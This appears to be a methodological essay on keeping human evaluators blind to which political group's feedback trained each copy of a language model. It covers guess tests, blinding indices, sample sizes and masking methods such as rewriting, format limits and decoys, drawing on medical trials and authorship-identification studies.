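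A team could measure the label's effect without training separate models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings. It would show all evaluators the same answers from an ordinary model and randomly tell them that the model was trained on liberals' ratings, that it was trained on conservatives' ratings, or nothing about its training. Any consistent difference between these conditions would come from the label. To avoid telling evaluators anything false, the team could use a model trained on both groups' ratings, mention only one of the groups, and explain the full design afterwards.

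## Guess tests of whether evaluators stayed blind

Experiments with labels can estimate how much a guess changes a score. A team can measure how often evaluators guess right by asking them which group's feedback they think trained the copy behind each answer, then comparing their guesses with the truth. Medical researchers seldom do this. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* cites a review in which only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported testing whether the blinding had worked.

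### How to ask

Researchers could ask evaluators, "Whose feedback do you think trained the model that wrote this answer, liberals' or conservatives'?" There is disagreement about whether to offer "don't know" as a third answer. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, argue against it. In a heart trial that some of them were running, 29% of patients at one hospital and 72% at another chose "don't know", and they attribute the difference to how staff and patients talked to each other. They would have people with no idea pick an answer at random, though they concede that some may skip the question instead. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials* recommends offering "don't know", because a count of right guesses can mislead on its own.

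A team can offer a "don't know" option and then press those who choose it for their best guess. A 1994 trial of a cholesterol drug did this, and *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* reprints its counts. The table shows how many people in each arm guessed that they had received the drug.

| How sure they were | On the drug | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly believed their guess | 90% | 58% |
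| Somewhat believed it | 68% | 43% |
| Said "don't know", then guessed | 48% | 44% |

People who said "don't know" could hardly tell, and those with strong beliefs could tell best, so it is worth also asking for a confidence rating. The rating can also help show when a supposedly blinded rater can tell the groups apart. In *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression* (2026), the blinded rater guessed 27 of 34 patients' treatments correctly a year later, with an average confidence of about 7.9 out of 10.

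The timing of the guess is harder to get right. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (2025), senior radiologists decided whether an AI had produced the diagnostic material before they gave their own diagnosis. If a team did this with political copies, every evaluator would be thinking about the training group as she scored. Asking after each score is better, but from the second answer onwards she knows the question is coming and may look for clues.

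Collecting all the scores first, then showing evaluators some of the answers again and asking them to guess which group's feedback trained the model, is probably safest. *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* recommends measuring blinding throughout a trial, but repeated questions could encourage evaluators to try to identify the group. A team that wants early guesses could take them from a separate panel that never scores anything. That panel might look harder for clues than ordinary evaluators do, so its accuracy would be roughly an upper limit on theirs.

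### Three ways to score the guesses

In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) used a guess test to check whether cardiologists could tell an AI's work from a person's. An AI or a sonographer (a technician who takes ultrasound scans) estimated how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Ten cardiologists reviewed 3,495 of these estimates and corrected them where they saw fit. After each one, they guessed whether it came from the AI or a sonographer, or said they couldn't tell.

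| Source of the estimate | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | 1,740 |
| Sonographer | 573 | 418 | 764 | 1,755 |

Bang's index, from 2004, gives each arm its own number:

Bang = (right − wrong) / all answers.

The index is (557 − 427) / 1,740 = 0.07 for the AI's estimates and (573 − 418) / 1,755 = 0.09 for the sonographers'. The index runs from −1, when everyone is wrong, to 1, when everyone is right. Researchers usually accept values between −0.2 and 0.2, or between −0.3 and 0.3 if they are less strict.

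The Simple index, which Petroff and colleagues proposed, gives one number for the whole study. It is the difference between the arms in how often people name the same source:

Simple = share guessing "AI" for the AI's work − share guessing "AI" for the sonographers' work.

Without the unsure answers, this is 557/984 − 418/991 = 0.14. It also runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for perfect blinding, but nobody has yet set a cut-off. Petroff and colleagues recommend dividing any "don't know" answers equally between the two guesses, which gives 0.08, half the sum of Bang's two indices.

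The James index, from 1996, treats "don't know" as the ideal answer. For two arms it is

James = ½ × [1 + d + (1 − d) × (w − e) / e],

where d is the share of "don't know" answers, w is the share of the remaining guesses that are wrong, and e is the share that would be wrong if guesses had nothing to do with the truth. The cardiologists were unsure 43.5% of the time, and 42.8% of their definite guesses were wrong, compared with an expected 50.0%. The index is therefore ½ × [1 + 0.435 + 0.565 × (−0.144)] = 0.68. It runs from 0, when everyone is right, to 1, and researchers usually treat anything above 0.5 as successful.

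The cardiologists in the heart-scan trial could tell the sources apart, but only slightly, since 57% of their definite guesses were right. He and colleagues concluded that they could not, and the trial does pass on both indices that have a cut-off.

Teams should publish the counts as well as the indices. In their text, He and colleagues assign the two Bang indices to the wrong arms, an error readers can detect only from the counts. The neonatal study reports indices of 0.007 and −0.031, but its radiologists made 407 right guesses and 378 wrong ones, so the second index must be positive.

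### When the indices disagree

The guesses in the next table are invented examples from *Unmasking three blinding indices*, relabelled for a liberal copy and a conservative copy. Each cell of guesses lists right, wrong and "don't know" answers, in that order. The last column shows the false gap among liberal evaluators, calculated from the formula with a guess worth 5 points (g = 5) and "don't know" worth 0.

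| Liberal copy | Conservative copy | James | Bang, each copy | Simple, without "don't know" | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 0 | 50, 50, 0 | 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, 0, 50 | 50, 0, 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 | 5 |
| 15, 0, 85 | 15, 0, 85 | 0.85 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0, 100, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | 1 | −1 and −1 | −1 | −10 |
| 50, 17, 0 | 8, 25, 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 and −0.52 | −0.01 | −0.1 |

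The James index is 0.50 in each of the first two rows, although evaluators in one row guess at random and half of those in the other know the answer. The James index also gives a perfect score when every evaluator guesses wrong, which would produce the largest false gap in the table. In the third row, the Simple index is 1 if the team drops the "don't know" answers but only 0.15 if it divides them equally.

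In the bottom row, about three-quarters of the evaluators reading each copy think liberals trained it. Both Bang indices are far outside the cut-off, but they nearly cancel, and so does the bias. *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?* (Gevers‐Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a trial of spinal manipulation for back pain. Most patients in both arms believed they had received the real treatment, so the indices were 0.55 and −0.43.

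The sum of the two Bang indices is the most useful number for a team worried about bias, because it equals the bracketed term in the false-gap formula. With g = 5, the false gap is 2 points even if each index is at the strict cut-off of 0.2. The back-pain indices fail the cut-off in both arms but would create a false gap of only 0.6 points, and guesses as good as the cardiologists' would create a gap of 0.8 points.

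The cut-offs are conventions and don't account for how much a guess matters to the person guessing. A team could instead decide how large a false gap it can tolerate, divide that size by its estimate of g, and use the result as the limit for the sum.

### How many guesses a team needs

When evaluators must choose and are guessing at random, the 95% uncertainty range around Bang's index extends about 1.96/√n on each side, where n is the number of independent guesses about that copy. To keep the range within 0.2 on each side, n must be at least 96.04, so the team needs about 97 guesses per copy. It needs that many from each panel, because liberals' and conservatives' guesses can differ.

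Even then, the whole range fits between −0.2 and 0.2 only if the estimate is almost exactly zero. The team would need about 263 guesses per copy to have an 80% chance of the range fitting within those limits when evaluators cannot tell.

A small guess test can easily make blinding look successful when the result is uncertain. *Unmasking three blinding indices* describes a test in which renowned soloists guessed whether violins were new or old. The indices were −0.09 and 0.14, and the tutorial counts the blinding as successful. But those indices come from only 33 and 36 answers, and their ranges reach as high as 0.25 and 0.44.

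The sum of the two indices is less certain than either index alone. With 100 guesses per copy, its range is ±0.28, so when g is 5 the false gap could be anywhere from −1.4 to 1.4 points. Narrowing the false gap's range to ±0.5 points would take about 769 guesses per copy.

These figures assume that every guess is independent, so a team can't reach them by asking a few evaluators repeatedly, because each evaluator applies the same stereotypes and habits to every answer. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back*, one person assessing patients answered "I do not know" every time, another had indices of 0.27 and −0.23, and a third was close to zero in both arms.

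Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of guesses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of guesses each person makes and ρ is the correlation between one person's guesses. If each evaluator guesses about ten of a copy's answers and the correlation is 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. The team then needs about 272 guesses, from 28 evaluators, to match 97 independent ones.

The correction can be large when a few people do all the judging. The ten cardiologists each reviewed about 174 of the AI's estimates. If the correlation between guesses by the same cardiologist were only 0.05, their 1,740 guesses would be worth about 180 independent ones. The range around the AI arm's index would widen from 0.04–0.11 to about −0.03–0.18, which includes zero, so there would no longer be evidence that they could tell the difference in that arm. The team should therefore pay for more evaluators before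 asking each one for more guesses.

### What if people guess from how good the answer was?

A guess test also picks up benign unblinding, such as when a liberal evaluator likes an answer and then guesses that it came from the copy trained on liberals' feedback. If that copy's answers do suit liberals better, many such guesses will be right, and the test will show unblinding that did no harm.

Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, found people guessing in this way. Women who were trying to conceive received either a procedure that scratches the lining of the womb or a sham. The procedure made no detectable difference to the chance of pregnancy. But among women who guessed at the end, 14 of the 17 who had become pregnant thought they had received the real procedure, compared with 44 of the 119 who had not become pregnant.

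These guesses barely distorted the overall result because pregnancy was about equally common in both arms, so guesses based on it were right in one arm and wrong in the other. If the procedure had worked, they would have distorted the result. Similarly, when evaluators guess based on how much they like a copy of the model, their guesses add to the sum of the indices only if they like one copy more than the other, which is what the team wants to find out.

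The heart-scan trial may have had the same problem. When cardiologists made a definite guess about one of the AI's estimates, they had changed it by about 3.5 percentage points on average, whether the guess was right or wrong, compared with 1.85 when they were unsure. Finding something to correct may have made them suspicious, though difficult scans could also explain both the corrections and the guesses.

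Doubts about validity have kept guess tests out of the main reporting standard for trials. *CONSORT 2010 Statement* removed an earlier request that researchers report how they assessed the success of blinding, citing a lack of evidence for the practice and theoretical concerns about the validity of such assessments. *CONSORT 2025 statement* did not bring it back. Its checklist covers who was blinded, how, and how similar the treatments were. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* explains that participants often know their own outcomes, so nobody can tell whether a right guess reflects failed blinding or a correct hunch that the treatment works. It still encourages researchers who run a test to report it in full. *TIDieR-Placebo*, a checklist for describing placebo and sham treatments, includes whether researchers measured blinding and what they found.

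The objection applies even more strongly to someone judging a chatbot. A patient's pregnancy and her belief about her treatment are separate things, usually months apart, whereas an evaluator forms her score and her guess from the same few sentences within the same minute. A guess test still seems worth running, because without one the team doesn't know whether its evaluators could name the groups. But the team should treat a high index as a reason to look further.

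### Separating a clue from a compliment

Medical researchers can ask participants early on which treatment they think they received. Petroff and colleagues recommend asking before the treatment has had an effect, but late enough for any leak of information to show. Half the women in Lensen and colleagues' study guessed soon after the procedure, before they could know whether they were pregnant. The indices were already 0.60 for the real procedure and 0.19 for the sham, so pregnancy can't explain them. Pain is a more likely reason, since it averaged 4.5 out of 10 after the real procedure and 1.4 after the sham.

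Someone reading an answer about rent control starts forming an opinion with the first sentence, so there is no equivalent early moment to ask for her guess. Asking for it before her score would stop the score from influencing the guess, but how much she liked the answer could still influence it.

Asking an evaluator why she guessed as she did probably helps more. Lensen and colleagues used an open question and sorted the replies into categories such as pain, bleeding, a hunch and pregnancy. Evaluators of the two copies could mark the words that gave the group away. A reply like "it said 'hard-working taxpayers'" suggests that the evaluator noticed a cue, while "it was well argued" suggests that she based her guess on how much she liked the answer. People aren't always good judges of their own reasons, though. Petroff and colleagues report that some heart patients who claimed to have definite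 information were relying on guesses or unlikely interpretations of some signal.

In a political study, researchers can also check how evaluators are guessing without relying on anyone's explanation. Suppose liberals and conservatives both read a very good answer about fixing a puncture. If the wording contains a cue, the two panels should tend to name the same group. If people credit their own side with whatever they like, liberals will say "liberals" and conservatives will say "conservatives". The check fails on openly partisan answers. Liberals like a liberal opinion and conservatives dislike it, so both would say "liberals" whether they were guessing from the wording or from how much they liked the answer.

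### The correct-guess-rate curve

Szigeti and colleagues went beyond testing for unblinding and tried to correct the result for it. Their correct-guess-rate curve, which they developed for psychedelic trials, estimates what a study would have found if only half the guesses had been right. For liberal evaluators judging two copies of a model, it would work like this:

1. Sort the scores into four piles, according to which copy wrote the answer and which group the evaluator guessed.
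2. Fit a smooth curve to the scores in each pile, so that a computer can draw new scores from it.
3. Build an artificial dataset with half its scores from the two right-guess piles and half from the two wrong-guess piles. Within each half, keep the original proportions of the two copies.
4. Calculate the gap between the copies. Repeat the draw 100 times and average the results.
5. Do the same for other rates of right guesses, such as 60% or 70%, and plot the gap against the rate.

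The invented scores below show the main step. Each copy has 100 answers, and 60% of the guesses are right.

| | Right guesses | Wrong guesses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal copy | 60 answers, averaging 65 | 40 answers, averaging 55 | 61 |
| Conservative copy | 60 answers, averaging 55 | 40 answers, averaging 65 | 59 |

The liberal copy leads by 2 points. If right and wrong guesses count equally, both copies average 60, which is the correct result if the answers were equally good and each guess moved a score by 5 points.

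But the same table could come from liberals who never thought about the training group while scoring, and the scores and guesses can't show which explanation is right. Suppose these evaluators gave 65 to answers they liked and 55 to the rest, and liked 60% of the liberal copy's answers and 40% of the conservative copy's. When the team later asked for guesses, the evaluators said "liberals" for every answer they had liked. The 2-point lead is then a real content preference, and the curve has removed it.

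The method therefore assumes that beliefs changed the scores rather than the reverse. Szigeti and colleagues acknowledge this and advise researchers to establish the source of the guesses before using the method. When their simulated data met this assumption, the correction cut the share of trials showing a false effect from 78% to 3%, and lowered the inflated estimate of a true 3-point effect to 3.04.

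Real data are often harder to interpret. In the back-pain trial, among patients who guessed their treatment correctly, those on the real treatment had 26.9 points less pain than those on the sham. Among patients who guessed wrong, the difference was only 3 points. The 14 sham patients who guessed correctly had an average pain score of 42.4, and the 35 who guessed wrong averaged 22.5. Believing they were on the real treatment might have eased patients' pain, or patients who still hurt might have concluded that they were on the sham. Gevers‐Montoro and colleagues found that guesses varied with how well patients had responded, which fits either explanation.

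The curve also uses 50% as the rate of correct guesses under perfect blinding, which is wrong if people know that one option is more common. In *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, the trial behind the re-analysis, participants could see that placebos outnumbered microdoses three to one in their envelopes. Someone guessing at random in those proportions would have been right 62% of the time, so the actual 72% is weaker evidence of broken blinding than a comparison with 50% suggests. A team comparing two copies can avoid this problem by showing equal numbers of answers from each.

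The artificial dataset isn't randomised either, because the evaluators' guesses determined how the answers were grouped. Szigeti and colleagues warn that the results are less reliable when the sample is small or nearly everyone guesses right. A team could reasonably report the corrected gap beside the original to indicate how much the guesses might matter, but not in place of it.

### More than two groups, and answers side by side

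When a team compares copies of a model trained by raters in three countries, a random guess about which group trained a copy is right a third of the time. With three or more groups, the overall rate of correct guesses can hide large differences between them. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception* (2026), participants took a placebo, 10 micrograms of LSD or 20 micrograms of LSD. They recognised the placebo and the higher dose more often than chance, but not the lower dose. The team should therefore publish a full table showing how often evaluators named each group for each copy.

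The James index can handle several groups, but the researcher has to choose the weights. Bang's index was designed for two arms, and Petroff and colleagues see no easy way to extend their own index to more. But some wrong guesses may not affect bias. If British evaluators favour whichever copy they think British raters trained and treat all the others alike, confusing the American copy with the Indian one doesn't change their ratings.

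The team could then record each guess as "my group" or "another group". The false gap between the British copy and another copy is 2g times the difference in how often British evaluators say "my group" for the two copies' answers. If they say it for 50% of the British copy's answers and 25% of the American copy's, and g is 5, the false gap is 2.5 points in the British copy's favor.

In a side-by-side comparison, the evaluator reads one answer from each copy and chooses the better one. The team would then naturally ask which answer came from the copy trained on liberals' feedback. Each reply assigns a source to both answers, so it counts as only one guess. Both Bang indices are therefore one less than twice the share of correct replies. With 97 pairs, the uncertainty range for the sum of the two indices is ±0.4, so the team needs about 194 pairs to match the precision of 97 separate guesses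 about each copy.

Seeing the answers together should also make guessing easier, since the evaluator only has to decide which one sounds more liberal. Under a standard statistical model, an evaluator who guesses right 60% of the time on single answers would guess right about 64% of the time on pairs. The nearest medical evidence comes from crossover trials, in which each patient tries both treatments. *Blinding and sham control methods in trials* describes a small crossover trial that found no sign of weaker blinding in the second phase, when patients could compare the two treatments. But those patients had to compare from memory, while an evaluator can see both answers at once.

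## Ways of masking the training group, and what they cost

If a guess test shows that evaluators can tell which group's feedback trained a copy, the team can mask the answers by changing their wording or presentation to weaken the cues. Style and dialect are much easier to mask than stated values, which are often what evaluators have to judge.

Several recent experiments measured how well a text's source can still be identified after rewriting. The recognition rates below all come from software, so they show which traces remain in a text but not how many a person would notice.

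### Deleting self-descriptions

A copy trained on British ratings might write "here in the UK". A program can search for group names, place names and similar phrases, and an editor can look for any it missed. Evaluators rarely need such phrases to judge the advice, so removing them does almost no harm to the evaluation.

A single detail, such as a self-citation, can help identify a writer. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to name the author of a text without web access or a list of candidates. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, identified the author of 80% of published peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, and 17% of those that did not. Reviewers who cite themselves may also be better known, so deleting the citations might not lower the rate to 17%.

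In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured what remained after they carefully removed identifying details. They had three AI models judge the work of nine models on scientific tasks. They removed model and company names, gave the output folders coded names, and hid what each run had cost, since prices can identify a company. They did not change the writing style.

Two of the judges were also contestants. For each, Brueckner and colleagues calculated how much higher it scored its own work than everyone else's, on average, then subtracted the same gap in the other judges' scores. The remaining difference was 0.83 points out of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.11 for Grok 4.5. The researchers could not tell whether the judges recognized their own work or honestly disagreed with the others about its quality. A team comparing copies of a model trained on different political groups'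 feedback would have the same difficulty explaining any own-group preference that remained after it deleted every label.

### Equalising length and format

The team can ask both copies for one paragraph of at most 100 words, without bold type or bullet points. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tried each restriction on four open models, then trained a classifier to recognise which model had written an answer. The classifier was right for 96.3% of ordinary answers, 93.0% of length-limited answers and 91.4% of plain-text answers, compared with 25% for guessing.

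*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) edited the answers after they were written, which removed more of the clues to their source. Before the edits, a classifier identified which of eight models had written an answer 81.4% of the time, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The researchers cut up to 15 words from each end of the answer, then removed the formatting, then the capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 67.0%. A classifier that could use only length, layout, punctuation and repetition fell from 52.4% to 25.6%, so most of the remaining clues were in the choice of words.

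Models from different companies are easier to tell apart than two copies of one model. Modarres and colleagues also tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on maths problems and compared each tuned version with its original. Classifiers recognised the tuned version about 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, averaged over several strengths of tuning. Guessing would give 50%. This comparison is closer to the two-copy study, although maths problems are very different from political ratings.

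Making answers equal in length can also remove something the team wants to measure. If training on conservatives' ratings made one copy of the model give shorter answers, and conservative evaluators prefer shorter answers, limiting both copies to 100 words hides part of a real preference.

### Rewriting every answer with one model

The team can also have the same outside model rewrite every answer, using the same instruction and without telling it which copy wrote which answer. Rewriting a text to hide its author is called authorship obfuscation. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary paraphrasing, which may keep the author's style, and from style transfer, which usually aims at a chosen style. An instruction to "paraphrase this" may therefore leave most of the cues to the training group in place.

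The table shows how often software identified the source before and after rewriting. Desai and colleagues instructed their rewriter to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the content.

| What the software had to identify | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of five chatbots, paraphrased (Sun) | 97.8% | 91.4% | 20% |
| Which of five chatbots, summarised (Sun) | 97.8% | 58.1% | 20% |
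| Which of eight models, paraphrased (Modarres) | 81.4% | 71.9% | 12.5% |
| The same, also cropped and stripped of formatting and punctuation | 81.4% | 55.9% | 12.5% |
| Which of two Llama models, with all of these changes (Modarres) | 62.1% | 54.7% | 50% |
| Author of an unpublished peer review (Desai) | about 41% | about 15% | near 0% |
| Author of a Reddit comment (Desai) | 16.8% | 10.4% | near 0% |
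| An author of a research paper (Desai) | 34.7% | 31.4% | near 0% |

The two Llama models are the closest match to two copies of a model trained on different political groups' feedback, because they belong to the same family and were hard to tell apart before rewriting. Heavy rewriting removed more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

Research papers barely changed, probably because their content identifies the authors. Advice against raising the minimum wage would be just as recognisable in any wording.

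An average can also hide cases where masking failed. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompted rewriting hid some authors much better than others. If evaluators guess at random on 80% of masked answers but correctly identify the group for 70% of the rest, their overall accuracy is only 54%. They may be confident about the answers they recognise, and confident guesses probably affect scores more. The team should look at the guesses for each answer.

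Rewriting also removes more than the author's identity. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) tested how language models rewrite text written in several varieties of English. With standard prompts, the models erased 10.26% of cultural markers, while semantic similarity to the original was 75%. Markers of politeness and tact disappeared nearly twice as often as distinctive vocabulary. Telling the models to preserve the markers cut the loss by 29%, but a team that wants to hide dialect cannot do this, because the markers would reveal it.

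In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), Claude Sonnet's rewriting of personal narratives reduced the variation between texts on 78% of 58 measures of style. This helps with masking because the texts are harder to tell apart, but it also gives evaluators less basis for preferring one text over another.

A rewriter may also treat the groups unequally. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) used a classifier to identify writers' language backgrounds from academic abstracts. After a language model rewrote the older abstracts, the classifier recognised as few as 11% of those by British English writers, while it recognised more of those by American writers. This suggests the rewriting shifted every group's writing towards American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models, all of which favoured Standard American English even when the user wrote in African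 American English.

A team that uses such a model to rewrite answers from a British copy and an American copy will change the British answers more. British evaluators would then see less of the phrasing they liked, so the measured own-group preference could shrink among them but not among American evaluators. A rewriter might also soften one party's opinions more than the other's, so the team should check the two copies separately.

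Heavier rewriting does not always reduce favouritism. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that small changes of wording made AI judges less inclined to prefer their own answers when those answers were worse, but neutralising the style further brought the preference back. The researchers concluded that it would disappear entirely only if judges' decisions were unrelated to what they believed was correct. If liberal evaluators still prefer answers from the copy of the model trained on liberals' feedback after heavy rewriting, they may simply agree with those answers.

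### Narrower questions and single claims

Rewriting does little to mask differences in topical emphasis, because a faithful rewrite keeps the considerations the answer raised. The team can limit these differences earlier by writing questions that require both copies to cover the same points. For example, it might give each copy the same four notes on rent control and ask for a paragraph that combines them.

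Modarres and colleagues tested their eight-model classifier on five kinds of task. It identified the source of 95% of answers that gave arguments or advice and 85% of explanations. The rate was only 39% when the models combined supplied notes and 36% when they rewrote a supplied passage. Each figure is based on 40 prompts, but the difference is large.

The drawback is that the narrow task changes what the study measures. Two copies that combine notes almost identically might still give very different advice about whether a town should have rent control. If people mostly ask chatbots for advice, a result from the narrow task is weak evidence of which copy they would prefer to use.

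Evaluators could also score single claims instead of whole answers. The team splits an answer about the minimum wage into statements such as "some employers may cut hours", mixes them with statements from the other copy, and asks how accurate or clear each one is. This removes the answer's length, layout and most of its tone. Short texts are also harder to identify. After the heaviest masking, Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right 22% to 27% of the time on 50 words and about 50% of the time on full answers of at least 400 words.

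Evaluators who see an answer's claims one at a time cannot notice what it left out, for example that one copy of the model never mentioned small businesses. Such an omission can mislead even if every claim is accurate. These evaluators also cannot judge whether the answer was considerate or well organised. Splitting the answer also does nothing to hide the training group when a single claim reveals it, as "Government has no business setting the price of labour" could.

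### Codes, short sessions and decoys

Some masking methods leave the text unchanged and limit what an evaluator can learn during the study. Assigning each copy of the model a new code for every question is easy, but it cannot work within a conversation, where the evaluator knows that one copy wrote all the replies. It can also fail across questions if the evaluator recognizes a copy by a recurring habit in its writing.

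Evaluators who read fewer answers are less likely to notice a habit that reveals the training group. To collect 1,000 scores, the team needs 50 people reading 20 answers each or 250 reading four each. The larger panel costs more to recruit and instruct, but it makes the scores, and the evaluators' guesses about the training group, more independent.

A decoy is an answer that carries one group's cues but comes from the other group's copy. Suppose the team switches the spelling in half of each copy's answers, from American to British or the reverse, so that spelling no longer indicates the source. If an evaluator who relies on spelling identifies the source correctly for 60% of the ordinary answers and 40% of the decoys, her overall rate is 50%, and the false gap disappears.

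Decoys work only if the team counts their scores. If the team discards them, the evaluator still guesses the training group correctly for 60% of the remaining answers, unless the decoys have taught her to distrust spelling. If the team counts them, part of the comparison rests on altered answers. That seems harmless when the change is a spelling like "colour", but much less so when it affects how an answer sounds.

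Convincing decoys are hard to make. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six language models a sample of someone's product reviews and asked for a new review in the same style. Most failed. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it had copied sentences and phrases from the sample far more than human writers reuse their own. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) found that hiding a writer's style generally worked better than mimicking one, though no human readers checked this. Removing dialect from both copies would probably work better than adding false dialect to one.

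Dialect decoys can also change scores for reasons unrelated to the training group. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes earlier work in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots lower as the chatbots used more of the dialect's features. It also describes studies in which models often lost a text's meaning and tone when converting it between the dialect and mainstream English. If a decoy scored badly, the team would not know whether evaluators had marked it down because of the group they believed had trained it or because the imitation was poor.

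### Checking whether masking worked

The most direct check is to have one panel of people guess the training group from the original answers and another from the masked ones. The panels are separate so that nobody recognises an answer they have already read. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct guesses from 60% to 54%, the team needs about 1,070 independent guesses from each panel. If each person makes ten guesses, and those guesses have the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, each panel needs about 300 people.

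A trained classifier is a stricter and cheaper test. The team trains it on masked answers, each labelled with the copy of the model that wrote it, then tests it on masked answers to new questions. The training text has to be masked because a classifier that has seen only the originals might fail on the unfamiliar wording, even if plenty of clues remain.

Asking a general chatbot to identify a text's source is no substitute for training a classifier to do it. In Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But even Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, apparently because it had seen too little of their writing. The two political copies would be new to any chatbot, so it might recognise a conservative opinion but miss a habit that separates the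 copies. A trained classifier could learn that habit from examples.

Even if the classifier can tell the two copies apart, people may not be able to. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 answers from each model, while an evaluator reads perhaps 20 and never learns which model wrote them. Software can also use details that few readers notice, such as the curly quotation marks and missing serial commas that Desai and colleagues' models cited as signs of OpenAI's models. And an evaluator who notices a difference between the copies must still connect it with liberals or conservatives before it can affect her opinion of the source.

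Gupta and Ishihara cite evidence that software is better than people at detecting imitations of a writer's style. In some studies, readers failed to detect a language model's imitations of individual writers. In another, software that verifies authorship detected GPT-4o's imitations. The studies used different texts and tasks, so the comparison is loose.

A classifier that performs no better than chance is reassuring if it had plenty of examples. It can still miss a partisan phrase that appears in only three of 1,000 answers, because it has almost nothing to learn from, so the team also needs the human test.

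The team still has to check whether the masked answers mean the same thing as the originals. Separate raters from both parties, who should not know which copy of the model wrote each answer, can compare the two versions and mark any change in the advice, the reasons or the strength of the opinion. An automatic similarity score is a poor replacement because it can stay fairly high even when masking removes politeness and tact. The team should report the changes separately for each copy, because masking that distorts only one copy's answers would bias the comparison.

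### When masking costs more than it saves

Suppose liberal evaluators really prefer the liberal copy's answers by 2 points. As in the earlier examples, g is 5 and evaluators guess right about each copy 60% of the time, so their guesses add a false gap of another 2 points. The team then rewrites every answer, and right guesses fall to 54%. Right guesses now exceed wrong ones by 8 percentage points on each copy, so the false gap falls to 5 × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.8 points.

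The rewriting has removed 1.2 points of bias. Whether it was worth doing depends on how much of the real preference went with it.

| Answers | Real preference left | False gap | Lead the team measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Masked, real preference intact | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Masked, half of it lost | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Masked, all of it lost | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If masking removes half of the real 2-point preference, the study loses 1 point, which is more than the 0.8 points that guessing still adds. The measured lead of 1.8 is close to the real preference only because these two errors nearly cancel. The team sees only the measured lead, in the last column, so it might attribute the whole fall from 4.0 to 1.8 to a reduction in the effect of guessing, when almost half of the fall was real preference that the rewriting removed.

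When evaluators guess equally well about both copies and always make a guess, masking reduces the bias from guessing by 4 × g × the fall in the rate of right guesses. If g is 5 and the rate falls by 6 percentage points, the reduction is 1.2 points. If g is 3, it is only 0.72 points, so masking would do more harm than good if it also removed 1 point of real preference. Masking is most useful when evaluators care a lot about which group trained the copy and the cue that reveals the group has little to do with what they are judging, such as the spelling in an answer about punctures.

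A team could reasonably score both versions, using a separate panel for each. If masking makes correct guesses about the training group much less common but hardly changes the liberal copy's lead, guessing probably had little effect on the scores. If the lead shrinks a lot, the result is harder to interpret, and the ratings of how well meaning was preserved become important.

### Adjusting for style in the analysis

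The team could adjust the scores instead of the answers. A regression can estimate how much evaluators reward warmth or length, then calculate the difference between the copies as if their answers had been equally warm and long. But this adjustment can erase a real effect of the feedback group.

Suppose 70% of the liberal copy's answers are warm, compared with 50% of the conservative copy's. Evaluators give warm answers 65 points and cool ones 55, whichever copy wrote them, and don't think about the training group. The liberal copy then averages 62 points and the conservative copy 60. If the team compares warm answers only with warm answers, and cool ones only with cool ones, the difference is zero.

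But liberals' feedback made the copy warmer, so the 2 points are a real effect of that feedback on how much people like the answers. Adjusting for warmth removes this effect and shows only what the feedback did in other ways.

If evaluators also used warmth as a sign of liberal training, the adjustment would remove that bias too. The regression cannot show how many of the 10 points for warmth came from evaluators liking it and how many came from their guessing the source. The adjustment would also leave bias from any cue the team had not measured.

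The adjusted figure is still useful for judging whether people would prefer one copy if both had the same style, and it belongs beside the unadjusted figure. If the style difference comes from a mistake, such as a shorter length limit for one copy, regenerating the answers is better than trying to correct the scores.

### Random labels instead of masking

Sometimes the team wants to study a copy's stated values. If the question is whether liberals prefer the liberal copy's views on the minimum wage, rewriting those views neutrally would remove what the team is trying to measure. The team can instead leave the answers unchanged and randomise what evaluators believe about the source.

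As with the swapped labels described earlier, half of each copy's answers name one group and half name the other. If evaluators believe the labels, the false gap is zero and the liberal copy's average lead comes only from content.

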